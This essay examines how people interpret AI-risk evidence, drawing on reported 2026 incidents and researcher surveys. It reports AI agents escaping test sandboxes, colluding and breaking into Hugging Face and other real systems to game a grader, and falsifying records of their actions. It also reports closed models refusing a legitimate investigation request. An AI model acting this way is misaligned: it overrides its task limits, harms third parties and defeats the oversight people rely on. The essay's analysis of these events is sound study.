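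Institutions don't keep everyone on the concern they began with, either. Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement around longtermism and worked largely on AI safety, now concentrates on AI ethics and is one of the movement's fiercest critics. Communities can change too. Bo and colleagues describe how the AI safety community responded to criticism by including more work on governance and on the wider systems around a model. Most of their study's participants came through a joint conference on AI safety and ethics, though Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers tends to put the two fields in separate tracks.

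A better test would follow people who took a community's funding without becoming part of it. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant. If they were still working on AI safety years after the fund disappeared, and similar professors without a grant were not, the money would have given them a lasting priority without any formative incident.

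## Do people who see the same incident draw the same lesson?

Most of the incidents described so far happened to different people in different years. Gebru and Hinton may have come away with different worries because they are different people, or because different things happened to them. The summer of 2026 allows a better comparison, because nearly everyone who works on AI risk heard about the same break-ins within a few weeks.

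On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. The fullest account of the models' behavior comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 8, OpenAI had started a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that was impossible because of someone's mistake. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program that graded them worked, so that they could fool it. In their written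 reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the contractor-built test environment had a live connection that nobody had noticed. ABC News reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

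### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who helped train Anthropic's models, announced that he was quitting the industry because the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

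Coxon gave slightly different reasons to different audiences. In his announcement he named recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves its own abilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had helped spur him to speak out, but that the problem was broader, as Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), his breaking point is competition combined with models that are getting harder to monitor, partly because they can tell when they are being tested. These reasons are compatible, and he gave all of them within a few days, but a reader's idea of why he left would depend on which account they read.

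He had joined Anthropic only four months before, in about May, which suggests that he was then still willing to help build its models, perhaps because he hoped it would be more careful than OpenAI, where he had worked before. He had changed his mind by September, and the break-ins came to light in between. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as a way to talk up the company's value, although he still owns part of OpenAI.

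Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade". His concern predates the break-ins. In 2019 he was the first author of a paper on how a trained system could come to pursue a goal its designers never chose.

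Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but one left the industry and the other stayed to work on the problem from inside.

### Was it a security failure?

Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". If the immediate problem is agents touching systems they should not touch, he thinks better security may be the more achievable first step. He also said alignment looks much harder than his own work, and he would not predict the future.

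Dinaburg and Hubinger disagree less than it sounds, and both could be right, because Dinaburg was talking about what people can fix now and Hubinger about what might happen by 2036. In August, their employers joined about a hundred other organizations in signing an open letter from OpenAI that called for collective action on cyberdefense.

Dinaburg's reading fits his profession, but other security people emphasize different parts of the incident. Nidhi Aggarwal, a senior executive at HackerOne, was more struck by how many agents had worked together. She told Hall that a large enough group of smart, motivated agents will eventually find a way in. Security practices developed around human attackers, who, unlike agents, have to sleep.

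LeCun made the security argument much more bluntly. In October he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the rogue agents on sandboxes (test environments) that failed to contain them, according to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. That title quotes LeCun on Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for the industry to slow down.

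LeCun had said much the same before any of these agents escaped. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human oversight. LeCun accused such companies of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would hold back open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

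"Leaky" fairly describes the environment in Anthropic's cases, where somebody had left a connection open. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because those models got out through a previously unknown flaw. If any sandbox with an undiscovered flaw counts as leaky, the remedy is to find every flaw before the models do, which gets harder as the models get better at finding them.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for a position between the security experts and the AI safety community. In 2025 they had argued that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity, and that utopians and doomsayers both go wrong by treating it like a separate species, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarizes their view. Their response to the break-ins, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), keeps the old name for their position but accepts that these were loss-of-control incidents.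 At more than 13,000 words, it is their most substantial writing on AI safety since the original essay. Their general outlook seems not to have changed over the summer, but they now give more attention to loss of control.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he thinks AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating even though none has happened yet. He doubts that self-improvement will run away, because people and organizations will still be bottlenecks and the models remain weak at things like intuition and creativity. So he can take the break-ins seriously without finding Hubinger's forecast any more likely.

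### Who is to blame, and who benefits?

Other critics focused more on the companies than on the models. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, published soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Gary Marcus gave several reasons for calm: it was a test, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the system was following instructions and trying to cheat on an exam, not setting its own goals. He still thought the incident should be a wake-up call. He wanted the industry to slow down or pause, and thought it would do so only if the law made companies liable for the harm they cause.

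This is close to what Marcus thought in 2023, when he signed the pause letter because he believed AI could be risky without being superintelligent. But he was responding to OpenAI's first, incomplete account of the incident, in which the models seemed to be looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to get around a check on how they had obtained them. "Cheating on a test" still describes this, but it leaves out the hundreds of agents that were supposed to be working alone, some of which risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

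Gebru's view in October was also consistent with her earlier position. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reports that she considers claims about existential risk overblown. She says executives such as Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman market faulty, unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture". Her view follows the argument she and her co-authors made against the pause letter in 2023, and it fits the lesson about corporate power that many people drew from her departure from Google.

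LeCun accuses the same companies of regulatory capture, but he thinks they want strict new rules that would shut out their competitors, while Gebru thinks they want to escape the rules that already exist. Both suspicions could be partly right, since a company might welcome a licensing system that keeps rivals out and still fight a lawsuit. But the two would presumably disagree about almost any actual bill.

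Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, drew a lesson about open models, which anyone can download and run. He called for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*) and for $100 million to help the users of his site build defenses. His company said the leading closed models refused to help it investigate the attack because their safeguards wrongly flagged the request as an attack. It used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

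Scott Alexander is skeptical of this story in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. He points out that the Chinese model only analyzed the records after the attack and did not defend anything. It explained some technical details but failed to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's business also benefits when open models become more popular. But Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he writes that the attackers got everything they wanted. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack died down partly because it had turned up little that would help the agents fool the grader.

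Delangue has a point that the victim of an attack should be able to use the best tools. The frustration was widespread enough that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort. The incident is weaker evidence that open models make the world safer overall. Marcus notes that attackers could strip the safeguards out of an open model, and he finds the net effect hard to assess.

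### Anthropic's two readings

The clearest change of mind came from Anthropic, which interpreted its own incidents twice. In July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The models' reasoning described the situation as a simulation, and Anthropic largely took this at face value. It also saw some reason for optimism because the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real.

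By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed two faults in the models as well as poor security. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its July account in an alignment assessment that also covered a newly discovered fourth incident, writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting the evidence in ways that let them continue, and recklessness, by being willing to do harm to finish a task.

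Several experiments led to this change. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems installed it from there. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, which it had edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of what it had seen, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system, so the evidence was not too subtle for the model to notice.

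Anthropic used the same method to rerun the internal research model from points in its record, and the model usually kept attacking. Its decision to stop, the good news from July, may therefore have been luck. The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were more reassuring. That model had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

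Anthropic now accepts both explanations. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed, and that they do not represent a new kind of misalignment. A security failure let the models reach real systems, and the models' own conduct explains why most of them carried on once they got there. LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes, made about three weeks after this assessment, is much closer to Anthropic's view in July.

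In the September reading, Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe in a model it was selling. That reading may suit Anthropic too, since the company cites it as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic published the Mythos 5 record so that others could check the analysis, and agreed to let METR investigate. The July reading had taken about a week, and the September one drew on six more weeks of work. At least in this case, new evidence changed the interpretation while the organization and its interests stayed the same.

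### Who was surprised?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, also changed her mind, though not about which risk comes first. She had written for years about a possible AI takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had got wrong before seeing the evidence. She had thought that a few agents happened to escape separately, that reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled, and that the agents wanted the answers to the test. She had not expected so many of them to help one another at their own expense, or to work so hard to falsify records of their actions.

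Cotra now thinks that AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about half a year earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Nobody can measure that distance, so the figure is better read as a sign of her alarm. But she had expected a milder incident and could have found one in the records, so she seems to have learned from the evidence, even though she already leaned towards concern.

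The attack did not surprise everyone who follows AI closely. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already led his group to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. This does not contradict Cotra, because he was writing about what the models were able to do, and most of her surprises concerned what they did with that ability. People who had assumed that isolated agents would not organize themselves therefore had much more to learn from the July attack than people who had worried only about capability.

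Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had paused training and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Alexander finds this reaction baffling, since Altman knows the literature on AI risk and should have expected something like this. In Stockdale's terms, Altman may have been shocked without being surprised. As the head of the company responsible, he also had good reasons to sound shaken, though Alexander notes that pausing training would be an expensive thing to do just for show.

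According to Alexander, the economist Tyler Cowen was reassured that agents had finally gone rogue and done little damage. Alexander compares this to feeling the light rain at the edge of a hurricane and deciding that the storm is not so bad. The comparison assumes that worse incidents will follow, which is what the two disagree about. People know from many past hurricanes that the center is worse than the edge, but they have no such experience with rogue AI agents. Still, the limited damage would be reassuring only if a serious danger would probably have begun with something worse, and Alexander gives decent reasons to doubt that, since the models keep improving.

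### What a few public figures can show

The readings of July 2026 show that well-informed people can draw different lessons from the same event, and Anthropic's change of mind shows that a reading is not always fixed in advance. A few cases are enough to establish that both patterns occur, but we can't infer from them how common either is, partly because of how these people came to public notice.

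Reporters who want a comment on a break-in tend to call people whose views they already know. If they call only people with predictable opinions, each person's interpretation will match their earlier position, whether or not evidence changes most experts' minds. That match would be weak evidence, as with the tester whose job is to find biased software, because the search was likely to produce it anyway.

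It is also too easy to match someone's reaction to their earlier positions after the fact. Marcus has long accused AI companies of hype, so dismissing the whole incident as marketing would have looked consistent too. He did cite an engineer's remark that OpenAI's report read like marketing. A fair test would have needed predictions, written in June, of what each person would think of a break-in in July. Comparing reactions with earlier positions also works best for people who have argued in public for years, and they are probably the least likely to change. There is little evidence of Coxon's earlier views except where he worked, and the only evidence of Dinaburg's is his profession.

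This evidence leaves out people who changed their minds quietly. Lambert believes a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. He also thinks life inside those companies distorts people's sense of how fast AI is progressing. More than 1,000 employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. The letter is a better guide to opinion than any single resignation, but we can't tell from it whether the same people would have signed in June.

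The break-ins may have affected the experts' audience more than the experts themselves. Coxon's announcement had over 115 million views by the next day, while researchers who had resigned over safety before him attracted much less notice. Lambert suggests that the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations had since made people more receptive to such warnings. Ovadya's warnings about online manipulation likewise found few listeners until after the 2016 election. Not everyone in the new audience agreed, and *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

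Even if everyone's interpretation of the incident matched their earlier position, that would not show that formative incidents were the cause. Delangue's interpretation fits his business, Dinaburg's fits his job, and LeCun's follows from a theory of intelligence he has defended for years. Isolating the effect of a formative incident would require finding people who had the same views and the same kind of work in June 2026 but had come to them through different experiences, then checking whether they disagreed about what happened in July.

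## What do surveys show about shocks and about the roots of disagreement?

After the break-ins of July 2026, reporters mostly called people whose opinions they already knew. Surveys reach thousands of researchers whom reporters don't call, and repeated surveys can show opinion before and after a shock. OpenAI released ChatGPT between two waves of the best-known survey series.

### Before and after ChatGPT

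AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results, and the longer 2025 journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares them with the earlier waves. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. "Human-level AI" in this table means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

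| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has an even chance of being feasible | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance that its long-run effect is extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance that its long-run effect is extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

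The forecast date for powerful AI moved by one year in the six years before ChatGPT and by 13 years in the fourteen months around its release. Over those fourteen months, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. A separate question on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had a median answer of 5 percent both before and after ChatGPT. The systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio therefore led the typical researcher to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to consider it more dangerous.

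The question about long-run effects told people to assume that human-level AI would exist at some point, so an earlier date gave them no automatic reason to change their answer. But it did bring the danger closer. The 2023 forecast gives human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 2022 forecast gave it 10 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2060, and a straight line between those points gives about 33 percent by 2047. If 5 percent of cases of human-level AI end extremely badly, and do so quickly, the chance of such an ending by 2047 rises from 1.7 to 2.5 percent. Ana, the imaginary researcher who changes fields for a risk above 2 percent, would then change fields, even though her answer to the survey question would still be 5 percent.

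Support for safety research, by contrast, rose almost entirely between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT does not explain most of the increase. AI Impacts did not run the survey between those years, so the increase could have been sudden or gradual, and only 167 people answered that question in 2016.

ChatGPT may not account for all of the 13-year shift either. By October 2023 researchers had also seen GPT-4, two widely publicized open letters and the first moves by governments to regulate AI. The sample also changed between the two surveys. In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, although authors from the original two gave almost the same date as everyone else.

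People seem to hold these dates quite loosely. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year in which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group put the even chance 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the whole shift after ChatGPT. It can't explain the shift, since AI Impacts mixed the two versions in the same way each time. The survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing as every task, and the answer was 2116. (That date had moved too, by 48 years.)

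Forecasts for particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, barely changed. Across 32 tasks, forecasts moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so their forecasts had less room to move. Still, ChatGPT seems to have affected researchers' general sense of how fast AI was progressing more than their view of any particular ability.

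None of this shows who changed their mind. The average could have moved because most researchers shortened their forecasts a little or because a minority shortened them a lot. Finding out requires surveying the same people again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this with respondents from 2016. It was apparently the first AI forecasting survey to do so, but it ended before GPT-3 appeared. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon".

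Another shock came in November 2026, when Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a 2023 survey, researchers had given AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind within 27 years. The proof doesn't quite meet the survey's terms, because the question ruled out human help and Alpöge steered the work. But it came so much earlier than expected that the survey's dates are best treated as a record of opinion.

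### A panel that questions the same people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in April and May 2026 both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected about nine months earlier.

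The panel's dates were still distant. Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents had given 2047 for a milestone that sounds harder, since it included physical work. The comparison suggests that whom a survey asks can matter as much as three years of progress. It doesn't mean that researchers became more skeptical in between, because the panel has different members and the question had different wording.

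The next survey wave covered harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, though superforecasters have tended to be skeptical that AI will cause extinction. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among AI experts.

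That wave closed on June 10, 2026, four weeks before OpenAI's agents began the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so it is a good record of opinion just before a shock. If the institute asks the same people the same question again, it can see which of them changed their estimates. AI Impacts could not do this for ChatGPT. The break-ins fell far short of 50 deaths or $100 billion, so anyone who raised their estimate would be treating them as a sign of what other agents might do.

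### One worry or a probability?

In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, only 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk as their top worry and 4.0 percent named alignment and control, while 8.8 percent named misinformation. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, by contrast, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Depending on which survey they cite, journalists could report that hardly any AI researchers worry about extinction or that nearly half do.

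Both results could come from the same people. Suppose 100 researchers all give extinction a 10 percent chance and all think AI is nearly certain to flood elections with falsehoods. They would all say 10 percent if asked for the probability of extinction, but if asked what worries them most, they might all say misinformation, because it is already happening and they feel sure about it. No one would then name existential risk, even though the whole group takes it quite seriously.

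AI Impacts' own data suggest something like this. AI Impacts also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent of respondents saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. So the two samples look fairly similar on a question closer to O'Donovan's.

Another result shows more directly that researchers can consider a problem important without prioritizing it. In 2023, AI Impacts described to respondents Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for, not what you want. 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

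The percentages in the London survey are small partly because O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers into 51 categories. A worry about losing control of AI could fall under existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0 percent), safety (1.6 percent) or disempowerment (1.0 percent). Those five add up to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. But malicious use, misuse, misinformation, manipulation and fraud add up to 32 percent when counted the same way, so even with the categories combined, people worried about losing control were not a majority.

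Each side has criticized the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for probabilities conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints, including one about the influence of effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI driving humanity extinct.

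In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey and criticizes the London one by O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts heard from 15 percent of the researchers it contacted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started their survey, and the 4,260 people in their analysis are 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part and sent an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about extinction would have no special reason to accept. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing. Grace also objects that they left out a fifth of the completed surveys, though they explain that they required respondents to tick a consent form.

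Grace's argument about sampling is the more convincing one. Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or something similar. Few of them can have taken the survey because they were obsessed with the subject. That kind of self-selection did occur in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which people at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. Their average answer before the event began was 50.5 percent. Even so, 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and comparing their jobs and citation counts with those of respondents can't fully reveal what they think.

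O'Donovan and colleagues have a stronger case about the probabilities themselves. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an experiment in which the institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction in two ways. The median was 5 percent among people who answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of dying by lightning.

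Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent really mean something as tiny as one in a million. Anyone who did, and wanted to enter a whole number, would presumably enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10 percent, and it would be strange if they all meant a minute fraction. This argument is convincing on this point, but AI Impacts also found an inconsistency between two groups' answers. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 5 percent. Another group's median estimate of the chance that this would happen because people were unable to control AI was 10 percent. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Perhaps the mention of losing control helped people imagine how it might happen, as Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability would predict.

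The London question is better suited to explaining risk priorities because respondents have to choose, while AI Impacts' questions are better for finding out which risks researchers believe in.

### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tried to explain why researchers disagree, which neither of these large surveys was designed to do. Field surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who work on machine learning. Field turned common objections to AI safety from transcripts of 42 interviews into nine statements and asked people how much they agreed with each.

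The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that "we can always just turn off our AIs" and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view, which holds that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

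The clusters are looser than their names suggest. In the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both, which is sensible if they think the danger is real but exaggerated.

Field suspects that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The survey asked people how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent (0.23 squared) of the variation in that opinion.

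The abstract overstates this ignorance. It says only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the body of the paper, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

Knowing the jargon is also a poor measure of whether someone has encountered an idea. About half of the sample agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, although most of them didn't know the name for the argument. The skepticism could also have come before the unfamiliarity.

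Field did run an experiment that could have separated the two. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. People became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people took part in this stage, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The result is decent evidence that five minutes of reading doesn't convert a skeptic, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a year of reading or a month of using ChatGPT.

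Researchers who worry about AI risks think, in line with Field's explanation, that skeptics haven't read enough about safety. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 55 percent of respondents thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

### Skeptics and worriers in one study

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a long exchange of arguments would bring the two sides closer. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants formed a concerned group, all specialists in relevant fields, and a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters. Both groups took in a great deal of new information and many contrary opinions, but neither moved far, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of their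 disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics at 0.12 percent.

The participants also looked for near-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. Answers to even the best questions could be expected to close only a small part of the gap between the two sides. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose both sides agree on a warning sign, such as an AI that copies itself onto outside computers and avoids shutdown.

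| | Chance of the warning sign | Risk now | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Skeptic | 2% | 0.12% | 2% | 0.08% |

If the warning sign appears, the skeptic's estimate rises about seventeenfold, but the concerned person's estimate rises by more percentage points, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 24. If the sign doesn't appear, the gap shrinks to 16 points, and the skeptic learns almost nothing because they expected that result. Both people are following Bayes' rule. Skeptics could therefore learn more than anyone else from a real incident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and the two camps could still end up further apart.

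The two groups were much closer on a broader question. They considered the chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would have severe effects such as a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The skeptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40. Much of their disagreement thus seems to be about how soon things could go wrong and how badly, more than about whether AI could do great harm at all. (The question changed both the time limit and the list of outcomes, so one can't tell which mattered more.)

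Track records don't settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people from the two groups made in the 2022 tournament. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute hopes, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that questions due in 2030 will show whether people who are good at predicting five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views on existential risk.

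The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common either view is. The groups differed in profession as well as opinion. Superforecasters earn their reputations by predicting ordinary events, for which it is often reasonable to expect little change, while specialists in a risk have usually chosen to spend their careers on it. Habits of thought from either background could persist through weeks of argument.

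### Weighing the explanations

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the top worries of different kinds of researchers, which gives a rough idea of how much several rival explanations could account for.

| Groups compared | Top worry | Share in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable / don't | Existential risk or alignment | 5% / 1% |
| Think AGI is inevitable / don't | Hype | 2% / 10% |
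| Women / men | Bias | 8% / 4% |
| Work in firms / in other sectors | Hype | 7% / 4% |
| Work in firms / in other sectors | Jobs | 9% / 7% |

**Expected timelines.** Beliefs about AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, are associated with the largest differences in the table. This is expected, since people who think AGI will never come have no reason to fear it. Even so, about 95 percent of those who think it inevitable named some other worry. Believing AGI is inevitable also doesn't imply expecting it soon. The best test of timing is probably AI Impacts' comparison of 2022 and 2023, when forecasts became 13 years shorter but the typical estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Expecting AGI sooner can make a researcher like Bengio treat a danger as urgent, but it doesn't appear to persuade many people that the danger exists.

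Field's clusters of beliefs about what AI is fit the public arguments well, and LeCun and Bengio each come close to representing one. But the clusters are partly circular as an explanation of why some people worry less, because the "tool" cluster includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The expectation that AIs will lack goals of their own does explain some of the difference, though Field can't say where people got it.

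The surveys hardly measure values. Field asked whether some AIs, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern for their own sake. A majority agreed, and the answers were largely unrelated to people's views on catastrophe. But the AI ethics and AI safety communities are divided over a different moral question. To test their dispute, researchers would have to ask people how they weigh a small chance of extinction against guaranteed harm to a disadvantaged group, and check whether the answers predict which risk they put first.

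Surveys offer little evidence that employers' interests shape which AI risks researchers prioritize. AI Impacts found that researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance of extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much, but also more likely to worry about hype and jobs, which doesn't suit their employers. None of the researchers in firms named environmental damage as their top worry, compared with 2 percent in universities. But "industry" includes both a bank's data scientist and someone with shares in OpenAI, so an effect confined to a few leading companies would not show up in the average.

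In Field's survey, safety researchers were much less inclined than other researchers to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry researchers 3.57. All the averages for safety researchers are multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, most of whom Field found through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Career selection could explain the gap, since people may have become safety researchers because they were already worried.

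**Gender.** Eight percent of women put bias first, twice the share of men. This might be because women more often encounter systems that fail them, and O'Donovan and colleagues had expected marginalized groups of researchers to have different priorities because of their position. But only 18 percent of respondents were women, so roughly two thirds of the people who put bias first were men. Gender influences this one priority but explains very little of the overall disagreement.

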